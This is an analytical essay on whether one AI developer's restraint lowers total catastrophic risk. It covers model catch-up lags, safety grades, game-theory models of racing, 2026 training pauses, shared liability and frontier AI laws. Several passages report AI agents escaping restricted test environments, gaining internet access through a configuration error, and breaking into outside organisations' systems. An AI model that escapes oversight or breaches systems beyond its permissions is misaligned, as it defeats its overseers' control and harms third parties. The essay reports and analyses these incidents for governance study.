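A company often overtakes itself, so seven weeks isn't quite the time a rival needs to catch up. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI also counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Comparing two rivals' models measures the gap more directly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and 47 days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Their scores were 161.3 and 161.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

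Companies further behind take longer to catch up. From January to May 2026, the best downloadable models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, or six months by a stricter test. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The true lag for downloadable models may be longer, because they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which the index can't include.

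These figures support the claim that another company would soon have a similar model, but not that rivals would do more dangerous work if a developer left. If a rival would finish its model in seven weeks whether the developer stays or leaves, its risk is already counted in *S*. To estimate *S′*, we would need to know how many extra models rivals would train, or how many safety checks they would skip or add, because the developer had left.

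The lags do help estimate how long a leader could delay a new capability by withholding a model. Suppose defenders will be ready for the capability on a fixed date a year away, and until then it carries a 1% chance of extinction, spread evenly over the year. A seven-week delay removes about 13% of that risk, preventing nearly 11 million expected deaths. If defenders start preparing only once the model appears, the delay postpones the risk without reducing it. A company that isn't in the lead can't delay the capability by withholding its model, but it may still avoid the separate risk from that model.

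Followers may also depend on the leader, because they can improve their models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an article on whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete at the frontier this way. If many of them rely on distillation, they would catch up more slowly with a model that its developer never released. The current lags would then make the leader look easier to replace than it is.

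### Whether the careful developers are safer

A company that claims to improve the odds needs a large *k*, meaning its rivals must be much more dangerous than it is. The most direct public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

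This supports the view that developers differ in how careful they are and that Anthropic is ahead of the others. But according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, and nobody can turn that difference into a ratio of risks. The grades cover matters such as transparency and governance as well as preparations for extreme failures. No company scored above a C− on those preparations, which are closest to the risk at issue here. Krueger was one of the seven graders, so the index isn't fully independent of the critics of marginal risk.

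A poor grade also doesn't mean a company adds more risk. A careless company with a weak model may be less dangerous than a careful one with the world's most capable model. Who would take over the work matters too. *k* might be close to 1 if Anthropic's staff and customers went mainly to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but much higher if they went to xAI, for which the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

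The differences may not last, either. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had cited their competitors. If careful companies become less careful when others do, a company can't assume that its present advantage in safety will justify years of further scaling.

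The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect two sets of incidents that became public that summer, involving the two companies with the highest grades. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that had been running with faulty settings since as early as April.

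We can't tell from the incidents which company is safer, because a company that tests more, looks harder for failures and publishes what it finds will seem to have more of them. But they do show that a company can rank near the top of the index and still lose control of a model during a test. In online discussions of the OpenAI incident, Krueger pointed out that the company went days without knowing that a model had escaped its restricted environment. He argued that a developer must demonstrate with very high confidence that a worse outcome is unlikely, not just believe it. A company that doesn't yet know what its model has done is also in a poor position to estimate *p*.

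### Which kind of case scaling is

How much risk one developer adds depends on the danger. One more model adds little risk of misuse if several companies already offer the same capability, and little risk from a flaw that all the leading models share. If the worry is that the industry is moving too fast for safety research, scaling is a threshold case, in which one developer makes a difference only if it helps push the pace past what that research can handle. The risks of escapes and accidents are mostly independent across developers, so each developer adds to the total.

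The summer's incidents fit the last description. If OpenAI had not run the test, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever Anthropic did, and OpenAI could not have protected the three other organisations by stopping its own work. Because the failures at the two companies were similar, they may have a common cause, but each company's failures harmed different victims. A catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once, but each developer that separately risks causing it raises the total chance that it happens.

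Skjerve and Lavik's three kinds of case describe different parts of the same developer's risk. Even if a terrorist could get the same help from a rival's model, it doesn't follow that a company's own model adds no danger. That inference would hold only if almost all the risk were of the overkill kind, and the company would need evidence of this for each danger separately.

Nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved. There is no reliable figure for the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe, or for how far different companies' risks depend on a common flaw. The safety grades rank companies but don't give a value for *k*. The lags between models help us estimate how soon a capability would appear elsewhere. They are almost no help in estimating *r*, because no leading developer has left the field and we haven't seen how its rivals would respond.

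A developer still has to decide without these figures. In the example where the others' risk is 5%, suppose its leaders think that rivals will either not react or become dangerous enough to raise that risk to 7%. Leaving would lower the total risk by 0.95 percentage points in the first case and raise it by 1.05 in the second, so it lowers the expected risk only if they put the chance of no reaction above 52.5%. Leaders who say their exit would make the world less safe are relying on some estimate of this kind. They could publish it, along with their reasons for expecting rivals to react.

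## Whether one developer's restraint changes what the others do

When one developer holds back, its rivals may rush to fill the gap, carry on as before, or slow down too. No leading developer has left the field, so we can't observe how the others would respond. But game theory can identify the conditions under which restraint would spread, and the conduct of AI companies since 2019 gives some evidence about whether it does.

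### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people are too quick to assume that AI development is an arms race. She first describes an arms race in which two players each own ten units of wealth and can spend one unit on weapons. If only one builds weapons, it takes everything the other has. In the table, the first number in each cell is the developer's gain or loss and the second is its rival's.

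| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **Developer builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. One developer's restraint gives its rival no reason to hold back too. It makes building more profitable for the rival, which gains 9 instead of losing 1.

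Repeating the game can help sustain restraint. Suppose each player holds back until the other cheats. A player who cheats then gains 9 once but loses 1 in every later round, so restraint can last only if both players expect at least nine more rounds on average. This will not restrain companies that think the race is nearly over.

Grace then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds.

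| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Developer builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now each player wants to do whatever the other does, as in the stag hunt that Krueger mentioned. Building alone loses 1 on average, so neither developer wants to be the only one building. But if the rival builds, the developer loses 6 by building and 10 by holding back. One developer's visible restraint can matter in this game because it may give the rival enough assurance to hold back too. With these payoffs, though, a developer does better by holding back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same.

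Under Grace's payoffs, developers face a prisoner's dilemma if the probability of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, no developer wants to build. Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10% to 25% would therefore put the companies in a prisoner's dilemma.

But Grace invented these payoffs for illustration, and under them, destruction is no worse for a developer than losing everything to its rival. If destruction is ten times as bad as losing, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of only about 8%. With those payoffs and a 15% risk, each developer does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back too.

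Whether a company should expect restraint to spread depends partly on how bad its leaders and its rivals' leaders think losing would be. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction will want to race even if the risk is fairly high. American companies could be in a stag hunt with one another and something closer to a prisoner's dilemma with Chinese ones, in which case restraint might spread within the United States but not to China.

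Payoffs describe what the players want, which may differ from what they ought to do. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can still be obliged to hold back because its own project is dangerous, even though it can't expect its example to persuade the others.

### What the leader's safety costs it

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which AI teams can go faster by being less careful. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

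Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. The follower will let the leader win if

*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. If its lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1, the maximum, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing to each other less and the enmity is only 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

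Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its lead is small also knows that it can take few safety precautions without losing that lead.

In this model, the teams choose their safety levels at the same time. Suppose instead that the leader publicly commits to full safety first. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, and has no reason to choose a lower one. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. So in this version of the model, one developer's restraint changes what its rival does. A leader that cared only about the total risk would hold back even though it would lose the race.

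This result assumes that the rival prefers to be safe whenever competition allows, and that only the winner is dangerous. The second assumption is false for accidents during testing, which any developer could have. But the result shows that a developer's restraint can have an effect even if a less careful rival takes its place, because the rival may become more careful once it has less to fear from the leader.

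Grace gets a similar result from a different mechanism, in which one side's safety research also helps the other. In her example, AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends everything on capabilities. If you spend everything on safety, you lose any chance of winning, but the rival gets half the benefit of your research. In her model, spending everything on safety is still the best choice. If the risk falls in proportion to the research, the chance of doom drops from 7% to 3.5%, which is worth more than an even chance of winning a race that neither side has made safe.

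Grace uses her models, which she doesn't claim are accurate, to argue that it is far from obvious whether a developer should go faster or slower, even when its rival is racing. Her argument seems right, and it counts against any company that treats racing as the only realistic response to competition. But the example works only if rivals use the research, so a company that relies on the example has a reason to publish.

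### GPT-2 and the spread of safety frameworks

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, partly because people might use it to produce fake news. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, treats this staged release as workable only if other researchers cooperated.

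OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 influenced one person's decision, but it took only one other team to make the technology available. An undergraduate announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish his version, but after talking to OpenAI he decided not to, partly because he wanted to support a norm of caution. Then, in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version, which they had trained using free cloud computing.

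Students copied GPT-2 within about six months, which is roughly what the replacement argument would predict. But a frontier model in 2026 costs too much for students to copy, so a developer has far fewer rivals to persuade. Researchers in 2019 also had less reason to fear GPT-2 than today's developers have to fear their own models. Shevlane reports that several attempts to change how researchers shared their work had only minor successes and that the research community resisted.

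Safety frameworks spread more widely. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. Meta and xAI published theirs early in 2025.

Amodei would call this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others adopt it to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

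This is a plausible way for restraint to spread, because researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures. Governments also deserve some of the credit for the frameworks. The British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the companies made the Seoul promises at a government-organised summit. Without those summits, fewer companies might have followed Anthropic.

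The frameworks also required little of developers at first, because a promise to stop at some future level of capability requires almost no sacrifice until a model approaches that level. Most of the imitation took place while the promises were still easy to keep. By the summer of 2026, models were approaching that level, and four leading companies had retreated from their promises to pause unilaterally.

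thezvi has another objection, which is that Anthropic has to stay near the front in order to lead by example, and so encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a company that slows down would lose some of its influence but not all of it.

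Rivals can copy a leader's capabilities as easily as its safety practices. Many researchers had thought about training models to reason at length before OpenAI released o1 in 2024, but rivals invested much more heavily once o1 showed that the method worked. A leader that withholds such a model may slow its rivals without persuading them of anything, because they don't learn which method to copy.

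### After Anthropic dropped its pledge

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

The executive's complaint is some evidence that the pledge hadn't slowed Anthropic's rivals. But Anthropic had never had to pause under it, so its rivals had seen only a promise. In a stag hunt, a promise to hold back reassures the other player only if it seems likely to be kept, and rivals could see that Anthropic's policy had exceptions.

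It is harder to say whether dropping the pledge made other companies less careful. In the retreats that the Future of Life Institute describes, the companies may have copied one another, or they may have faced the same competition and reached the same conclusion separately.

By August, the race seemed to have slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had not formally agreed to slow down, but that the White House was planning to vet frontier models and that other AI leaders had endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body to test them.

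An AI company that slows down can't tell whether its rivals have also slowed down or just have nothing ready to release. A few weeks without releases are therefore weak evidence of shared restraint, especially since companies do most of their training in private.

### The September essay and OpenAI's pause

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, these evaluators could see the company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and publish their findings independently, within some limits on confidentiality and security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied almost immediately, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but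 I Love People More'*. He also supported access for independent evaluators.

This is the clearest example in 2026 of one company acting first and a rival following. But the companies promised openness, and neither had to delay a model to keep its promise. thezvi argues that both promises have partly failed, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and have not given evaluators the same access as employees. By the end of November, Anthropic had at least begun working with embedded evaluators.

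Even partial access could matter more than such a small concession suggests. The 80% figure from Grace's game shows how sure a developer may need to be before it is safe to hold back. A company can't become that sure from a rival's blog posts, but it might if evaluators it trusted could confirm that the rival had stopped a training run. Companies may therefore find it easier to copy one another's pauses if they have already copied one another's inspections.

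In September, Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because of how fast AI was helping to build better AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought every frontier company should act as if that incident had happened to it. By his own account, then, a rival's accident helped change his mind, but he did not mention any rival's restraint as a reason.

Employees may also have influenced both companies. Amodei's essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from employees of AI companies. If staff at several companies ask for the same thing at once, their employers may make similar changes without one following another.

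Eight days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

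OpenAI paused alone for eleven days. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this came at a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI hasn't given a figure. The leading model on Epoch AI's index typically keeps its place for seven weeks, more than four times as long as the pause, so the pause alone was unlikely to lose OpenAI its position.

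No rival seems to have paused in response that month, but this is weak evidence about whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back. OpenAI stopped until it had fixed a problem, which even a company that cared only about its own interests might have done. A rival could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI takes security failures seriously, but not that it would hold back when nothing had gone wrong.

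It would also be hard to tell from rivals' releases whether they had taken advantage of OpenAI's pause, because a company that releases a model in September has usually done most of the training earlier. We would need to know what the company was training in September and what it had planned to train.

### Anthropic's delay in November

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is better evidence, because Amodei said it did not follow any incident or credible concern about one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Epoch AI's figures, six weeks is most of a typical lead.

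The delay affects pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time.

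Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving later models' capabilities (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If AI research is accelerating as fast as Amodei fears, even two weeks without the newest model could set Anthropic's research back significantly. But Anthropic can keep using its previous model in the meantime, so the size of the setback depends on how much better the new one is.

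Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article. But a broker also began recommending the shares that day and the company joined an MSCI stock index, so we can't tell how investors would have reacted to the delay alone. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down is in AI companies' financial interest because each new model costs more than the last.

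If he is right, restraint costs a company less than people suppose, so rivals can copy it more easily, but it is also a weaker sign of good intentions. A rival that sees Anthropic's shares rise may slow down for the same financial reasons, which would still reduce the risk. But the rival would have less reason to believe that Anthropic would keep holding back once caution became expensive.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, said these limits could rise as safety methods improve, and asked for proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each new capability threshold. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay. It was probably already preparing the essay, since a few hours is very little time to settle a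 company's position. So the timing does not show that Anthropic's delay changed OpenAI's plans.

The essay does suggest that OpenAI sees its situation as something like a stag hunt. OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to similar standards, and it wanted shared standards so that more careful companies would not be "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A company that wanted to hold back but lacked assurance about its rivals would write this, but so could a company that wanted an excuse. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was true until somebody offered that assurance.

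OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Publishing progress could also increase risk, because in the racing model, rivals who learn that they are only slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. Evidence about safeguards seems more likely to reassure them than evidence about capabilities.

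Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman about slowing down, and his company would receive fewer orders if developers trained fewer models. If one developer gives up chips, Nvidia can sell them to another, an effect that a two-player game-theory model leaves out. If chips are scarce, a pause by one company could speed up its rivals even if none of them wants to exploit it.

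### What a better test would look like

We could test whether restraint spreads only if a company held back for a reason its rivals didn't already share. After a shared scare, several companies may slow down because they have all learned the same thing. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without any agreement because hardly anyone has a reason to do it. If developers saw a training run the same way, they would all hold back without any of them following another.

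The company should then announce both the delay and the original starting date before that date arrives. Anthropic's run had been due to start in November, but it announced the delay at the end of that month, so its rivals had little chance to respond before the delay was well under way. Someone outside the company would also have to confirm the delay, as under an agreement.

Most importantly, somebody has to know what the rivals were planning before the announcement. Embedded evaluators could record each company's scheduled training runs, the computing power set aside for them and the number of people working on safety, then compare those plans with what the company did in the three months afterward. A rival that kept to its schedule would seem unaffected, but it might have been about to speed up and decided against it.

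A company that had already decided on a delay could randomly choose which of the next ten weeks to announce it in. If rivals changed their plans soon after the announcement and not before, the announcement would be a more likely cause than news that had reached all of them. One trial would still prove little, because there are only a few frontier developers and each has other reasons to change its plans. Several trials by different companies would be more convincing.

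Evaluators would also need a way to learn why a company had changed course. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competition law might treat it as a cartel. A company with that worry might follow a rival's slowdown but avoid saying so. Public statements could therefore understate how much one developer's restraint influences others.

Anthropic's delay lasts until at least January, so it could still provide part of such a test. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind postponed a planned training run during that time without having had an incident of its own, that would be some evidence that restraint spreads. If either company moved a run to an earlier date, that would be some evidence for the replacement argument.

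A developer that has to decide before then doesn't need to be confident that its rivals will follow. In the earlier example, its own project carried a 1% risk of disaster and its rivals' projects 5%. Suppose that, if it held back, the rivals' risk would fall to 3% if they followed, rise to 7% if they took advantage, and otherwise stay the same. Holding back would lower the expected total risk unless the rivals were at least 47.5 percentage points more likely to take advantage than to follow. A company would need good evidence about its rivals to be that pessimistic. None of the episodes since 2019 clearly shows a company speeding up because another had paused, although outsiders could rarely tell if one did.

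## Whether society has good reason to enforce restraint, and the means

A community has good reason to enforce restraint if having all frontier developers scale less would serve the common good or justice, and if the available pressure could make them do so without unacceptable downsides.

### Would less scaling serve the common good?

If one company pauses, its rivals can take over the work. A general slowdown prevents this among the developers it covers, so it removes more risk than one company's pause but also delays more of the benefits, such as new medicines.

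Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing every frontier developer by a year would delay treatments that would have saved two million lives. If we count only people alive today, the slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than two million in eight billion, or 1 in 4,000. Someone who thinks a year of extra safety research would cut the risk from 5% to 4% expects 40 times the reduction needed, while someone who thinks the risk will be the same whenever the models arrive has no reason to wait. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a delay would make AI safer.

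A pause in training might not make AI safer. Researchers learn about the dangers of new models partly by experimenting on them, and if chips accumulate during the pause, companies could advance suddenly when it ends. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, see a similar problem with a ban that covers only the use of AI. Investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end, and society would then get much more capable models all at once, without having tested the intermediate ones. This is a good reason to limit training as well as release, and to lift any limit gradually.

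Restraint in one country can also help people in others, because a pathogen or an escaped AI system can spread across borders. Suppose American developers add four percentage points to the risk of extinction and Chinese developers add two. An American law that halved the American share would lower the total from about six points to four, and Chinese developers would have to double their share to cancel the gain. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so most of the lives saved would be in other countries, which tempts each country to leave restraint to the others. But the two-point reduction would still mean nearly seven million fewer expected deaths among Americans, so a country could have good reason to restrain its own developers even if it cared only about its own people.

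### What experts and the public expect

The best evidence of what specialists think comes from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they knew about.

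The experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible for addressing a risk) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

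So these experts didn't think the government's responsibility relieved developers of theirs. But their ratings don't show whether a single developer has an obligation of its own. The study's definition of responsibility combined who should lead, who has the skills and who contributes to the harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask separately who would make the decisive difference. The experts also rated developers as a class, so someone who thought one company's restraint was futile could still have given developers a 5.

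The study gives some support to the claim that group restraint would serve the common good. The experts estimated that if companies and governments carried on as usual, the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 would be 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% from competition between developers. With cost-effective precautions, their estimates fell to 12% and 7%.

There is some reason to be cautious about these numbers. A catastrophe was defined as more than $100 billion in damage, which would include Hurricane Katrina, at an estimated $125 billion. Forecasting tournaments on much larger disasters produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. And the experts had to imagine the precautions for themselves, so we don't know how many had slower scaling in mind.

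Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. That autumn, 64% of respondents to a Future of Life Institute poll said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for such limits, and both polls predate the incidents of summer 2026. Respondents also give up nothing by answering a poll, whereas a real limit might delay a treatment they need. The polls are better evidence that a norm of restraint could win support than that people have sufficient reason to back it.

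### Free riders and good intentions

In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no pause followed. Writing about the letter in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik compares AI companies to subway passengers. Everyone benefits if everyone pays, but each passenger does better by riding free while the others pay. Similarly, everyone benefits from careful AI research, but a company that skips the precautions gets ahead of those that take them and still enjoys the safer world they create.

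Juvshik concludes that good intentions won't be enough. He argues that regulation is often the only alternative when trust and goodwill can't prevent free riding. He adds that it has to carry penalties, since passengers, for example, might not pay their fares if nobody punished fare-dodgers. For AI, he suggests large fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

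If anything, the subway comparison understates the harm a reckless developer could do. A fare-dodger costs the subway a little money, whereas a company that races may endanger other people. That danger strengthens the case for enforcement, but it doesn't excuse the company while enforcement is lacking. Juvshik himself notes that philosophers tend to regard free riding as unethical.

Some means of enforcement fall between goodwill and government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described farmers, herders and fishers who had managed shared resources for generations under rules they made and policed themselves. They could usually see who was cheating, and they punished cheats lightly at first. Frontier developers are few enough to do something similar, but they can't see inside one another's data centres, so any enforcement weaker than law needs a way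 to detect cheating.

### Blame and the workforce

Blame is the easiest way to enforce restraint, but people need information to assign it. New state laws provide some by making developers publish their safety frameworks. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves buyers to judge them. But while an investor can avoid a loss by not buying, a customer alarmed by a safety framework can't protect herself from a pathogen made with the developer's model by cancelling her subscription. The pressure therefore has to come from voters, employees and customers who care about what happens to strangers.

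It may also have little effect on someone who believes the replacement argument. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he feared making the Terminator real. He then decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and went full speed ahead. Critics could have blamed Musk for that decision, but they couldn't have assured him that his rivals would stop.

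Employees have more power when they act together, because a company can't quickly replace all of them. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The project continued with other companies, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Employees can also use their power for purposes other than restraint. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days.

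Whistleblower protections make it safer for an individual employee to report risks, but they do little to help large groups of engineers refuse to start a training run. California forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers in Illinois must also have an anonymous reporting process and update the reporting employee every month, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

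Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if AI destroys jobs quickly, labour movements in many countries could unite behind an enforceable international ban on frontier research. In the short run, this might mean opposing policies that reduce the harm to workers, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They grant that the strategy is ethically dubious, that mass unemployment could feed authoritarian politics, and that the plan might be self-defeating if people found out about it.

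That last difficulty seems especially serious for anyone who wants the community to enforce restraint, because the community's own good reasons are what justify enforcement. If the ban's supporters rely on hiding its purpose from the workers they want to mobilise, they are treating those workers as a tool, and the workers would have little reason to trust them afterwards.

### Investors, insurers and shared liability

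Investors can refuse to fund a reckless developer, but they have limited reason to. Someone who puts $1 billion into a company can lose no more than $1 billion, whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion. Insurers pay for losses, so they have a reason to charge careless companies more or to demand precautions. But an insurer covers only what the developer would have to pay, so the premium won't reflect the full danger if courts would rarely hold the developer liable or could never make it pay the full amount.

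Friedman's proposal addresses the second of these problems. At present, a company's liability effectively stops at what it can afford, and victims bear the rest of the loss. He would make the other frontier developers pay the remainder, as American states make insurers contribute when another insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

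Suppose an AI system causes $1 trillion of damage, and the company responsible can pay only $200 billion. Under Friedman's scheme, a rival assigned a quarter of the remaining $800 billion would owe $200 billion. If that rival saw a 1% chance each year of such a disaster at another company, its expected cost would be $2 billion a year. Halving the chance would save it $1 billion a year, so it would have good reason to spend up to that much on inspecting the other company, giving it better safety tools, or anything else that achieved this. Friedman titled a shorter version of his proposal *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* for this reason. Rivals would watch one another because they would share the liability, and they know better than most regulators what to look for.

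Because the formula counts computing power, a company would also owe more as it scaled, but the scheme would not limit how far it could scale. The scheme's weakness is that a careful company and a careless one with equal computing power and revenue might owe the same, unless the formula also measured how well they controlled their models.

Companies might take more risks if others shared the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. But he notes that this could bankrupt a company that was close to an important advance in safety, and its staff might then go to less scrupulous companies. For such cases he suggests alternatives, including loans that the responsible company would have to repay.

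American nuclear power provides some evidence that shared liability leads companies to police one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators may have to help pay for a serious accident at any one plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants, the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. But most of the operators weren't competing for the same customers, so they had less reason than OpenAI and Anthropic to hide their methods from one another. They also feared that another accident would bring much harsher regulation, so we can't credit liability alone.

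Shared liability also cannot cover the full damage from a large enough disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If six developers could each pay $1 trillion, $10 trillion of such a loss would remain unpaid, and after human extinction nobody could sue. Friedman also concedes that the scheme depends on courts holding companies liable. It would be most useful against serious disasters that society survives, and it would lower the risk of extinction only to the extent that precautions against those disasters also prevent extinction.

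### What the law requires

None of the four main laws on frontier models limits scaling itself.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers | Limit on scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents | None, though the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
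| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | None |
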